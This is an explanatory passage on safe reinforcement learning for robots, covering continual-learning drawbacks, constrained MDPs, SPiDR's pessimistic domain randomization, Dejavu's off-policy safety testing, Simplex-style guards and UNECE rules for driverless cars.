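Some of Jeen's experiments show that further training isn't always worthwhile. He continued training several methods designed to handle new tasks without practice, using 250,000 simulated steps of new experience, and none consistently improved. In another test, models trained on poor data and then on a better dataset ended up no better than models trained only on the better dataset. The robots in the previous experiments improved within minutes, so these failures may be due to the training methods, but they still matter to an engineer deciding whether to update a policy that works.

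### What continual learning costs

The delivery robot shows the first drawback, forgetting. By the time it has adjusted to carpet, it has forgotten how hard to push on tile and has to relearn this each time. Large networks have a similar problem because they use the same weights in many situations, so training on one can worsen the response to another. Forgetting does no harm if the old situation never returns, so Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues count as forgetting only the loss of information that would have helped predict the future.

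The usual remedy is to keep training on some old data. Siegert and colleagues kept up to 200,000 past samples during the first stage of training, favouring the most varied ones when the buffer was full. On the final track they kept only 5,000, accepting some forgetting so that the policy could adapt faster. When they first tried starting with no old data, the car soon drove as badly as it had at the beginning of training.

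The second problem is loss of plasticity, where a network gradually becomes less able to learn. One cause is dead units. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs and returns zero if the total is negative. Suppose the total is x − 2 and the input x is always between 0 and 1. The unit then always returns zero, and small changes to its weights don't change that, so training no longer adjusts them.

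Siegert and colleagues tried to prevent this with continual backpropagation, which resets units that contribute little, and with a penalty that pulls the weights back toward their starting values. In simulation, slightly more than 70 percent of the ordinary policy's units died, compared with 60 to 65 percent with these protections. Between the fifth and fifteenth minutes on a new track, the ordinary policy cut its lap time by 0.28 seconds and the protected one by 0.59 seconds. But dead units aren't a complete measure of how well a network will learn. Another policy, first trained on all the recorded data at once, had almost no dead units and was still the slowest.

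Some networks may be more prone to the problem. When Lewandowski and colleagues trained agents to pursue interactivity, deep networks with a common type of nonlinear unit soon failed, while deep networks without it kept learning. The networks that kept learning can represent only linear functions, so they are too simple for most robot tasks.

The third drawback is that the policy in use is no longer the one engineers tested. With the settings As and colleagues used, the actor changes 62 times after each episode, and a parking episode lasts about four seconds. These small changes accumulate, so a success rate measured in the morning may not hold by the afternoon. According to Behdin and colleagues, Lyft's developers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they tested theirs extensively before using it everywhere.

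Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies aren't safer, because conditions change. A policy tested on a new robot is in effect untested on a worn one. They recommend monitoring a learning system continuously and keeping an older policy ready to take over. Their argument is strongest for long deployments. Over a few hours, a robot usually wears very little, but a bad update can ruin its policy within minutes, as it did on the race car.

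Engineers can avoid part of this risk by training a copy of the policy on new data while the tested version stays in control, then testing the copy before they switch. Certifying repeated updates this way is a separate problem. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, but they want the agent, rather than a person, to decide when to update. This is the hardest part of their proposal to accept for a robot that can injure someone, because the person who decides when to update usually also checks the result.

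## Why a policy that is safe in simulation can be unsafe in reality

A robot that could injure someone needs a limit on harm as well as a high return. Engineers could subtract something from the reward for each collision, but they would then have to decide how much progress one collision is worth. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. Each step produces a reward and also a cost, which is zero if nothing harmful happens. The policy then has to solve:

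maximise over π: J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

J is the expected return, C is the expected sum of costs, discounted like the rewards, and d is the cost limit. In the *SPiDR* experiments with the four-legged Go1 robot, for example, a step has a cost of 1 if any joint goes beyond 75 percent of its limit, because the legs can then hit each other and the robot may fall.

Many algorithms solve this problem by training the policy on the reward minus a weight times the cost. They raise the weight while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lower it while the cost is below the limit. An algorithm called CRPO uses no such weight. It updates the policy to reduce the cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit, and to increase the return otherwise.

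The limit applies to the average penalty per run, so it allows rare disasters. If the penalty for hitting a person is 5,000 and the limit is 10, the policy can hit someone in two out of 1,000 runs and still meet the limit.

### Training uses up the whole limit

Suppose a delivery robot earns more reward the faster it drives, and its expected cost in the simulator is 2.5 times the square of its speed. If the cost limit is 10, training settles on 2 metres per second, where the simulated cost is exactly 10. If real floors are a little more slippery and the cost is really 3 times the square of the speed, the real cost is 12, which exceeds the limit. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would stay well within the limit in both simulation and reality, but training doesn't leave this margin because the slower speed would lower the return.

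In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings*, Han and Feng (2026) trained policies with five methods on PointGoal2, a simulated task in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering hazard zones or knocking into vases. The cost limit was 10, and the average training costs all ended up between 9.4 and 10. When they tested the policies in new simulated environments with different physics, the cost rose to 29.6 for the policy trained in a single simulator and to 35.9 for the one trained with domain randomization.

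When harm is rare, a much smaller error in the simulator can push the cost over the limit. Suppose the robot hits a person in two of every 1,000 simulated runs but four of every 1,000 real runs. The simulator is correct for 99.8 percent of runs, but the real cost is 20, twice the limit. It would take about 5,000 real runs to tell the two rates apart reliably.

Simulators also tend to be least accurate about harmful events. These events usually involve contact, which is hard to simulate, and engineers have few recordings of them because they try to prevent them. In the ManiGuard tests, for example, the simulator predicted success well but was almost useless for predicting safety violations.

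### How an average can hide a dangerous variant

Domain randomization normally applies the safety limit to the average cost over all the simulator variants. Suppose a policy costs 0 in 90 percent of the variants and 100 in the rest. Its average cost is 10, so it meets a limit of 10. If the real system resembles one of the bad variants, the real cost is 100, ten times the limit.

A policy that is safe on average across the simulated variants might satisfy a company that owns thousands of robots, if their floors vary in the same way as the variants and the company cares only about total harm. But a single robot in one building works on the same floor every day, so if the policy is unsafe on that floor, its safety on other floors doesn't help.

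Training a policy on a wider range of simulated dynamics doesn't necessarily make it safer. In a simulated race car task, *SPiDR* widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies trained with domain randomization still broke the safety limit in the test environment.

They also give an example in which averaging isn't the problem. An agent chooses once between two actions and then stays forever in one of two states. The busy state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the idle state gives neither. In every simulator variant, the first action leads to the busy state 51 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. In reality, the figures are 52 and 51 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 50.49, training picks the first action, whose simulated cost is exactly 50.49. Its real cost is 51.48. The excess is only 2 percent,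 but changing how often each variant appears can't remove it, because all the variants are identical.

### How SPiDR makes training more cautious

SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", raises the simulated cost wherever the simulator seems unreliable. It starts from a bound on the real cost:

C_real(π) ≤ E[C_ξ(π)] + (γL / (1 − γ)) × E[D_W(p_ξ, p_real)]

The first average is the policy's cost over the simulator variants ξ. The second is the average error in the next state, over the variants and the states and actions that the policy visits in them. D_W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one next-state distribution into the other. If both environments are deterministic, it is the distance between their next states. L is the most that the policy's expected real cost can change per unit of distance between starting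 states.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the simulated next state is off by an average of one millimetre, and moving the robot a metre changes its expected cost by at most 50. The second term is then 99 × 50 × 0.001 = 4.95. To guarantee a real cost of at most 10, the simulated cost has to be at most 5.05.

The bound requires the cost to change smoothly with the state. If a one-millimetre change in position can make a robot step off a ledge, and falling has a cost of 100, L is at least 100,000 per metre. The second term is then 9,900, which makes the bound useless.

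Nobody can calculate the second term without data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it from how much the variants disagree. It gives several of them the same state and action, and each one predicts a next state. The disagreement v is the variance of these predictions, summed over all the numbers that make up the state. SPiDR then replaces the cost c with:

c + λv

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If cars with different motor strengths all get a light touch of throttle, their speeds stay close together. If full throttle spreads the speeds ten times as far apart, the penalty is a hundred times as large. When the researchers mapped the penalty for a pole balanced on a cart, it generally grew with the force applied. For all but zero force, it was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small error soon makes it fall.

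The algorithm adds little to ordinary domain randomization:

1. Draw many simulator variants for practice, and give each one a group of further variants that serve only to measure disagreement.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action and let the practice variant produce the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. Run every variant in the group for one step from the same state with the same action, and calculate v from their predictions.
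4. Add λv to the cost, discard the group's predictions, and continue from the practice variant's next state.
5. Train the policy on the resulting data with any algorithm for constrained problems.

In the three tasks used to test group size, eight variants were enough to keep the policies within the limit. Groups of up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

If the penalty is at least as large as the error term in the bound for every state and action, the penalised simulated cost of any policy is at least its real cost. So if a policy's penalised simulated cost is at most d, its real cost is also at most d, which is the safety theorem.

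### Results on robots and in simulated tests

The researchers trained policies for two real robots entirely in simulation. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow speed commands within the joint limits described above. On both robots, policies trained with plain domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's policies met the limit in simulation and in reality.

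SPiDR's cautious policies did not earn a lower return than domain randomization on either robot. Its race car earned a higher return because it drove more slowly, while the other cars often overshot the target. On the Go1, return fell by a similar amount for both methods when the policies moved from simulation to the real robot. The safety result also held when the researchers retrained the Go1's policies with proximal policy optimization instead of Soft Actor-Critic.

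The researchers also tested RAMU, an algorithm that guards against unfavourable dynamics. It followed the commands in 12 percent of Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. They think RAMU fell mainly because it had trained in a single simulator without varied parameters. Each policy had ten trials on the Go1 and five on the car. With no falls in ten trials, SPiDR's true fall rate on the Go1 could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

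Six further tasks used a second simulator with different physics in place of reality. SPiDR met the limit in all six, while domain randomization and training in a single simulator failed in all six. SPiDR and RAMU performed similarly on four of these tasks, but SPiDR did much better on the race car.

An engineer could instead keep the ordinary cost and lower its limit in the simulator. Policies trained with limits of 7.5 and 0 had a lower cost on the real race car, but it was still too high, partly because the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met a limit of zero even in simulation. A lower limit also requires the same caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

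To choose λ, the researchers first use the simulator to find a range in which the penalty is about as large as the cost. They then try the largest value in that range on the real robot and reduce it until the real cost is close to the limit. The first real run is safe only if the starting value is large enough, and judging that requires some knowledge of how accurate the simulator is. Because the researchers tune λ on the real robot, the good returns are not purely the result of training in simulation.

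### When all the variants are wrong together

Disagreement between simulator variants is a useful proxy for error only if the real dynamics are close to those of the variants. TOCABI's policies trained on hard floors and fell on a soft mat. If every variant has a hard floor, they all predict that the foot stops at the surface, so the penalty for disagreement is zero where the simulator is most wrong.

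The penalty can also make the opposite mistake, discouraging an action because its outcome is random even though the simulator is accurate. For example, if a simulator includes the roll of a fair die, its copies will produce different results even though each one simulates the die perfectly.

The researchers state conditions that exclude the soft mat. With high probability, they show, the largest error of any variant for a given state and action satisfies:

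largest error ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

Here n is the number of variants that make predictions, and the other constants don't depend on v. The last two terms shrink as n grows. ε bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between reality and the average of the variants. This divergence is infinite if reality produces a next state that has zero probability under every variant. A foot that sinks into the floor is such a state, so the result doesn't apply to the mat. The paper calls the ε term "irreducible model mismatch" because adding variants doesn't reduce it.

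The result also requires the variants' predictions to differ by at least some minimum amount everywhere. A large enough λ can then cover the ε term as well, but an engineer who doesn't know ε can't tell how large λ must be.

The simulated race car provides some evidence that the method can work beyond these conditions. Its training simulator left out the forces between tyres and road, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit, probably because the penalty made the car drive more gently, which also reduces skidding. This accidental benefit requires the missing effect to be dangerous in the same situations where the variants disagree. For example, a humanoid that walks more slowly may still fall on a soft mat.

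In all six simulated tasks, the penalty was large enough to cover the measured difference in cost between the training and test environments, though barely for the walking humanoid. The researchers could check this because a second simulator stood in for reality. On a real robot, the same check would require running the policy before knowing whether it is safe.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and the assumed range of dynamics, but does not certify a particular policy in a particular real environment. They propose testing each policy on real data before release.

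*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, separates formal guarantees of safety from statistical and empirical evidence. In those terms, SPiDR has a formal guarantee under assumptions that are hard to check, and encouraging empirical results from a few trials. Kim and colleagues find little evidence for methods that build safety into the policy itself, at least for long manipulation tasks.

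### Planning for the worst variant

Robust constrained methods replace the average over variants with the worst case:

maximise over π: min over ξ of J_ξ(π), subject to max over ξ of C_ξ(π) ≤ d

These methods would reject the policy that costs 0 in most variants and 100 in the rest. But the variant with the worst return may not be the one with the worst cost. A delivery robot may be slowest on thick carpet and most dangerous on ice, so the algorithm has to keep track of both variants.

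To make the calculation manageable, researchers often let the worst-case dynamics vary independently for each state and action. A real floor might be icy or dry throughout, but in the calculation it can be icy whenever the robot brakes and dry the rest of the time, so the resulting policy may be more cautious than any real floor requires.

Putting a price on cost can also fail in the worst case. Suppose the limit is 10 and an algorithm can choose between three policies:

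| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 100 | 20 |
| Moderate | 50 | 10 |
| Timid | 20 | 0 |

The moderate policy is the best one that meets the limit, but no penalty makes the algorithm choose it. The reckless policy scores highest if the penalty is below 4 per unit of cost, and the timid one does if it is above 4. At exactly 4, these two each score 20 and the moderate policy scores 10.

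In an ordinary constrained problem this does no harm, because a policy that sometimes acts recklessly and sometimes timidly can achieve a return of 60 at a cost of 10, which is even better. A property called strong duality ensures that the right penalty on cost leads to the highest return the limit allows. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a two-state example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* to prove that this property can fail when the dynamics are uncertain. Methods that rely on such a penalty may then miss the best safe policy, although the proof doesn't show that they always will.

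Their own algorithm avoids Lagrange multipliers by adapting CRPO to use worst-case estimates. They prove that, under certain conditions, it finds a policy close to the best one that meets the limits. In a grid world and Mountain Car, it stayed within the worst-case limits, which ordinary CRPO could exceed. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda (2025) instead train the policy against an opponent that chooses unfavourable dynamics. They report significantly better results than standard algorithms in robustness tests.

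Robust methods solve the averaging problem, but they cover only the worst case among the dynamics that the engineer thought to include. If the engineer left out soft floors, robust methods protect against them no better than SPiDR does.

### Becoming less cautious as evidence arrives

SPiDR sets the policy's level of caution during training and keeps it fixed afterwards, but a robot gathers more information about its environment once it starts to act. Han and Feng use this information to adjust the level of caution. As in Rapid Motor Adaptation, a network uses recent experience to estimate a few numbers that summarise the dynamics. Other networks predict the range of total costs that could follow an action, not just the average.

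A setting called η determines which part of that range the program averages. Suppose an action has a 90 percent chance of causing no further cost and a 10 percent chance of causing a cost of 50. At η = 0, the program averages all the outcomes, which gives 5, and accepts the action because the limit is 10. At η = 0.8, it averages only the worst fifth of the outcomes, which gives 25, so it adjusts the action to make it safer. This adjustment takes less than 10 milliseconds and leaves the networks' weights unchanged. The robot starts with a high η and lowers it as the estimate of the dynamics improves.

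To set η, the program compares two quantities. Let ε(N) be the typical error in the estimated dynamics after N observations, and let L_c be the most that each unit of this error can add to the cost. Let Δ(η) be the cost that the extra caution saves. The policy stays within the limit if:

Δ(η) ≥ L_c ε(N)

If the remaining error could add 3 to the cost, the program needs an η that lowers the cost by at least 3. Han and Feng measure all these quantities in simulation before release. Their guarantee therefore assumes that the measurements also hold in reality and that the real environment falls within the range used for training. The guarantee also applies only after a minimum number of observations, so it doesn't cover the robot's first moments in a new environment, when the robot's estimate is worst.

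The table gives average results in the new simulated environments. In the driving task, an automated car travels in a line of human-driven cars, and the cost rises when neighbouring cars close in on each other quickly or with little space between them.

| Method | PointGoal2 cost (limit 10) | PointGoal2 return | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |
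| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
| Adversarial training | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Adjustable caution | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |

The new method was the only one to meet both limits, and it earned higher returns than SPiDR. Most of the safety improvement seems to come from estimating the dynamics, since even without the adjustable caution, the method's cost in PointGoal2 fell to 10.1, with a return of 54.2.

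The comparison puts SPiDR at a disadvantage because Han and Feng trained it across much wider ranges than its developers used in PointGoal2, and they acknowledge that its penalty can become too strong when the ranges are wide. The adversarial method in the table disturbs the agent's observations rather than the dynamics, so its poor results are weak evidence about the robust methods in the previous section. None of these tests used a real robot or car.

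The method also assumes that the environment stays the same after release. If a car has become less cautious on a dry road and then reaches ice, its estimate is out of date and it is not cautious enough. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for such changes.

### What pessimism costs

The real cost for the delivery robot in the earlier example is 3 times the square of its speed. An engineer who knew this could let it drive at 1.83 metres per second. If a pessimistic method uses a factor of 4 instead, the robot drives at 1.58 metres per second, which is 13 percent slower, and its real cost is 7.5, a quarter below the limit of 10.

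Comparing SPiDR with domain randomization in the table above would overstate how much return SPiDR loses by staying within the limit, because domain randomization gets its higher return by breaking it. A fairer comparison is with the best policy for the test environment. In the original simulated tests, SPiDR came reasonably close to that policy in four of the six tasks. But in Han and Feng's tests, it sometimes stopped the agent completely, which avoided harm but kept the agent from reaching the goal.

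The penalty can be so large that no policy meets the safety limit, even one that would never cause harm in reality. Suppose the penalty is at least 0.15 at every step, whatever the agent does, even if it stands still. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties add up to at least 15, which exceeds a limit of 10. SPiDR's conditions make this more likely because they require the variants to disagree by some minimum amount everywhere. If λ is large enough to cover every possible error, the penalties from that minimum disagreement alone may exceed the limit.

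The safety theorem does not cover such cases, because it assumes that some policy satisfies the penalised limit. According to *SPiDR*, the remaining options are to improve the simulator or to learn safely on the real system. For example, an engineer could measure the floor's friction and narrow its range in the simulator. Halving the spread of the predictions cuts the penalty to a quarter, which may be enough to make the problem solvable again. Narrowing the range without measuring anything would reduce the penalty just as much, but without reducing the real error.

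## Testing and guarding a policy on the real system

Pessimistic training makes a policy more cautious, but it doesn't show that the policy is safe on the real system. Engineers can check by running the policy there and counting failures, which works well for common failures but badly for rare ones.

### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a robot completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Its engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. If one trial fails, they need about 470 trials in total to claim the same 1 percent bound. In general, n trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n at 95 percent confidence.

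Showing that a robot fails less than once in a million runs would take three million runs without a failure. At one minute each, with no breaks, those runs would take 5.7 years. To show that its cars cause less than one death per 100 million kilometres, a developer would need to drive them 300 million kilometres without a death. That would take a hundred test cars almost seven years, driving day and night at 50 kilometres an hour, and the developer would have to start again if it changed the policy.

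The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble normal use. If all three hundred runs take place on the same dry floor, they are closer to a single trial of how the policy handles different floors, and a policy that falls on every wet floor could pass every run.

Testing this way also exposes people to the policy while its safety is still in doubt. A policy with a failure rate of 5 percent will fail about 15 times in 300 trials.

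### When one simulator both trains and tests the policy

Simulated trials cost little money and hurt nobody, so developers rely on them to find rare failures. But even three million simulated runs only give a precise estimate of the failure rate in the simulator. If the real robot falls in 2 percent of its runs, always on soft ground, and the simulator has no soft ground, more simulated runs won't reveal the problem.

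Using the same simulator for training and testing makes this worse, because a policy that has learned to exploit the simulator's errors benefits from them again in the test. Singh exposed such policies by running them in a separate physics simulation. However, two simulators may share a mistake, such as treating every floor as rigid, and only data from the real system can rule that out.

### Estimating harm before the new policy acts

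Many robot owners already have a policy that works safely but want a better one. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, uses the old policy to avoid both the circular test and the risky trial. The old policy keeps running the real system and collects data, which a program uses to estimate how much harm the new policy, called the candidate, would cause. The candidate takes over only if the estimated harm is low enough.

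The estimate relies on importance weights. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a crowded corridor, with an average penalty of 10, or a longer route with no penalty. The old policy takes the shortcut 20 percent of the time, and the candidate would take it 40 percent of the time. In 100 recorded runs, the robot takes the shortcut about 20 times and the long route about 80 times. Each shortcut gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, because the candidate would take it twice as often, and each long route gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted average penalty is (20 × 2 × 10 + 80 × 0.75 × 0)/100 = 4, which matches the candidate's true average of 0.4 × 10.

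A real run contains many actions, so the program multiplies the ratios for every action up to the moment a cost occurs. This calculation uses movements and costs from the real system, not the simulator, so even a badly wrong simulator doesn't invalidate the test. A bad simulator only produces worse candidate policies, which fail the test or need more data to pass it.

The old policy must sometimes choose the actions that the candidate prefers. If the old policy never takes the shortcut, the recordings contain nothing about the corridor, and no weighting can replace the missing data. A policy that always chooses the same action in the same state can't supply suitable data for a candidate that would act differently.

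### Deciding when there is enough evidence

The weighted average is uncertain, so Dejavu calculates an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost and compares that with the limit. Engineers want to check the bound as data arrive and stop as soon as the candidate passes. An ordinary 95 percent bound doesn't allow this, because it is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. Checking it after every run gives a candidate that exceeds the limit many chances to pass by luck.

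Dejavu instead keeps the score of an imaginary bet. It rescales the weighted cost of each run to a number Y between 0 and 1, and rescales the cost limit in the same way to m. The program starts with one unit of money and bets that the costs will be below the limit. After each run, its money K becomes:

K × (1 + λ(m − Y))

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the program sees the run. If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, these bets are fair or losing ones. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the betting goes on. With α = 2.5 percent, the program approves the candidate once its money reaches 40. The engineers can look after every run because the theorem already covers every possible stopping time.

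Developers must not train or select a candidate policy using the data they will test it on. Otherwise, they might pick one that merely fits chance patterns in those recordings.

### Approving an endless series of updates

A test with a 2.5 percent chance of approving an unsafe policy may be acceptable once, but over 40 updates the chances could add up to 100 percent. Dejavu therefore sets one limit on the total chance of such errors over the system's whole life and divides it among the tests.

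In the simplest schedule, test j gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Their total never exceeds 1, however many tests there are. With a budget of 5 percent, the first three tests get 2.5, 0.83 and 0.42 percent.

Dejavu improves on this schedule by carrying a successful test's allowance over to the next test. This stays within the budget because, if the approved candidate was safe, the test made no error and its allowance is unused. If the candidate was unsafe, the error has already happened, and the budget limits the chance of that first error. Dejavu also holds back part of each allowance so that engineers can test another candidate on the same data if one fails. The table compares the two schedules for a 5 percent budget when every candidate passes.

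| Test | Simple schedule | Dejavu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 2.12% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2.79% |

The saving in data is smaller than it looks from the table, because the data needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Under the simple schedule, the tenth test needs about twice as much data as the first for an equally good candidate.

The candidate's margin below the limit matters more. When random variation in the weighted costs is the main obstacle, halving the margin quadruples the data needed. If the limit is 8, a candidate with a cost of 7 needs about four times as many runs as one with a cost of 6.

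### Three benchmarks without hardware

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, using a second simulation with different settings in place of a real physical system. In the first two tasks, for example, the motors were 10 to 30 percent stronger in the second simulation than in the training simulator. In the third, IcyLake, an agent crosses a small frozen grid. A setting that governs how reliably its moves succeed was 50 percent in training and between 30 and 40 percent in the second simulation.

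| Task | A step costs 1 if the agent | Cost limit | Average steps used on the stand-in | Weight kept after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | runs faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 million | 80% |
| PointGoal | is in a hazard zone or by a wall | 8 | 8.65 million | 92% |
| IcyLake | is on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 98% |

Each task had 20 training runs. The error budget was 7.5 percent for the updates plus 2.5 percent for the chance that the starting policy was unsafe. Dejavu stayed within this budget on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other two safe methods, SPiDR and a 2015 test by Thomas and colleagues that hardly improved the policy. A method that learned directly on the stand-in earned the most reward but often used policies that broke the limit.

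Twenty runs are only a rough check on whether the rate of unsafe policies stays within the 10 percent budget. Even if none had produced an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent. The comparison with SPiDR also depends on what counts as real data. SPiDR used none for training, but the researchers chose its penalty by running its policies on the stand-in for the real system, and they did not count those trials.

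### How similar the candidate has to be

The product of many ratios can become very large. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the old policy to choose each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. One such run could dominate the estimate. In practice some ratios are below 1 and partly offset those above 1, but the estimate is reliable only if the two policies behave very similarly.

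Dejavu encourages this by penalising candidates in training for moving away from the old policy. It also caps the product of the per-step ratios, at about 2.7 in the experiments. A steady ratio of 1.1 reaches that cap after eleven steps. Large policy changes therefore have to be made as a series of small ones, with each approved candidate collecting the data for the next.

The guarantee assumes that no weight reaches the cap. When the cap cuts a weight, the estimated cost is too low, and the last column of the table shows that this happened in all three tasks. If the 20 percent loss on HalfCheetahVelocity was spread evenly over the steps, under the paper's formula the estimate could be too low by as much as 20, four times the limit. The formula describes the worst case, and separate measurements of the approved policies' costs supported the method. But those measurements required running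 the policies, which Dejavu is meant to make unnecessary.

The test also needs a lot of data, even for a candidate that never causes harm. On HalfCheetahVelocity, a run with zero cost increases the program's imaginary money by less than 1 percent. The money must reach about 53 for the first candidate to pass, which takes about 430 such runs of 1,000 steps each. A cost limit a hundred times lower would take about a hundred times as many runs. Dejavu removes the danger of testing but, like ordinary trials, it cannot practically test for very rare harms.

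At fifty steps a second, 9.57 million steps take 53 hours. A warehouse robot could collect that many during normal work, but a heating controller would again need more than a century.

Two further conditions may be hard to meet. The first policy has to be safe, so the method can't help with a new kind of robot that has no safe controller yet. The guarantee also assumes separate runs that start in similar conditions, with dynamics that never change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run continuously and change over time. If a robot's gears are wearing out, for example, last month's recordings may not match how it moves now.

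### Handing control to a simpler policy

An approved policy can still run into a dangerous situation, because the safety limit applies to an average. Engineers can add a guard that watches the system and takes control when danger is near. The usual design, known as Simplex, pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify is safe. The complex controller may be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse, because the safety argument depends on the simple one.

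*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses this design to let a robot learn from scratch on the real system. A trigger switches between a learning policy, called the student, and a controller based on a physical model, called the teacher. The engineers define a safe region by limiting quantities such as the robot's lean, then shrink these limits by a fixed factor to get a smaller inner region.

The student acts freely inside the inner region. When the state reaches the edge of that region, the trigger hands control to the teacher, which has to keep the robot within the outer limits and bring it back inside the inner ones. The student then takes over again.

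The space between the two boundaries allows for delay. Suppose a robot must not lean more than 20 degrees and the inner boundary is at 14. If it is tipping at 60 degrees a second and the teacher's first command takes 50 milliseconds to have an effect, the robot leans another 3 degrees before the correction begins, which leaves 3 degrees to stop the fall.

The student also learns from the teacher's rescues. The system stores these separately from the student's own experience and draws more training examples from the rescues when the robot is close to danger. Ordinary random sampling would rarely pick them, because the robot spends little time close to danger. With batches of five examples and the simplest settings, a robot halfway up the paper's danger scale would learn from three rescues and two of its own actions.

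Mao and colleagues tested the system on a real four-legged robot, a simulated one and a pole balanced on a cart. They report that it was effective and that it prioritized learning safety before performance. Tests on three platforms support the design, but only the mathematics behind the teacher can justify a claim that the guard almost never fails.

### What the guard assumes about the dynamics

The guard's mathematics relies on a model of how the robot moves, and that model can also differ from the real dynamics. Suppose that in the earlier one-number system, x′ = ax + u + w, the deviation x must stay below 10, the disturbance w can be as large as 1, and the simple controller can push back by at most 2. The engineers believe that a is 1.1 and have the simple controller take over when the deviation reaches 8. By their model, the next deviation is at worst 1.1 × 8 − 2 + 1 = 7.8, so the controller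 reduces the deviation.

If a is really 1.2, the deviation after the same handover grows to 8.6, then 9.3, then 10.2, which is outside the limit, even though the controller is applying its maximum correction. The controller would have had to take over before the deviation reached 5, so a modest error in the model has halved the region from which it can recover.

Mao and colleagues criticise earlier guards for assuming that the simple controller is safe, which can be false when the real system differs from its model, for example in freezing rain. They designed their teacher to adjust to such surprises in real time. But a better controller doesn't help if the ground becomes so slippery that no available action can keep the robot upright. The teacher also has to detect the danger, and a limit on how far the robot leans gives no warning that the next step is onto a weak floorboard.

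A guard's assumptions are still easier to check than those of a full simulator. The guard predicts only a few quantities over a short time, and its estimates can all be pessimistic without slowing the robot in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues describe such methods as rigorous tools for keeping low-level limits if the modelled dynamics hold. In long manipulation tasks, they find that formal support is weak where contact matters most. A robot arm can stay within every speed and force limit and still cause damage, for example by putting a hot pan on a plastic tray.

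### How regulators judge a driving simulation

Car developers can't avoid simulation, so regulators have to decide when to trust its results. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026.

The forum's work takes the form of both a global technical regulation, which each participating country decides how to bring into its own law, and a UN regulation under an older agreement on vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft UN regulation on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

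Under the rules, a manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, explains that the evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must specify the roads, weather and traffic for which they designed the system. Authorities judge whether the simulation is suitable evidence and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. The draft sets no numerical standard for the car's performance.

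It sets none for the simulator either. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, writes that manufacturers must describe each simulator's assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any mismatch between simulated and real results. The required quality depends on the risk involved. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and stands to gain from strict requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would add a similar requirement for manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations.

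The European Union's approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, includes criteria for assessing results from virtual tests.

Suppose a manufacturer compares simulated and real braking distances on dry and wet roads at up to 60 kilometres an hour and finds they agree to within 5 percent. The simulator is then credible for braking in those conditions. The comparison doesn't support using it on snow, or for predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road. London's examples of validation at rFpro are similarly narrow. The company checked its simulated lighting, fog and clouds against theory, and a camera model against both theory and experiments. These checks concern what the car's sensors would detect, so they can reduce the sensing part of the sim-to-real gap but not errors in simulating how other road users behave.

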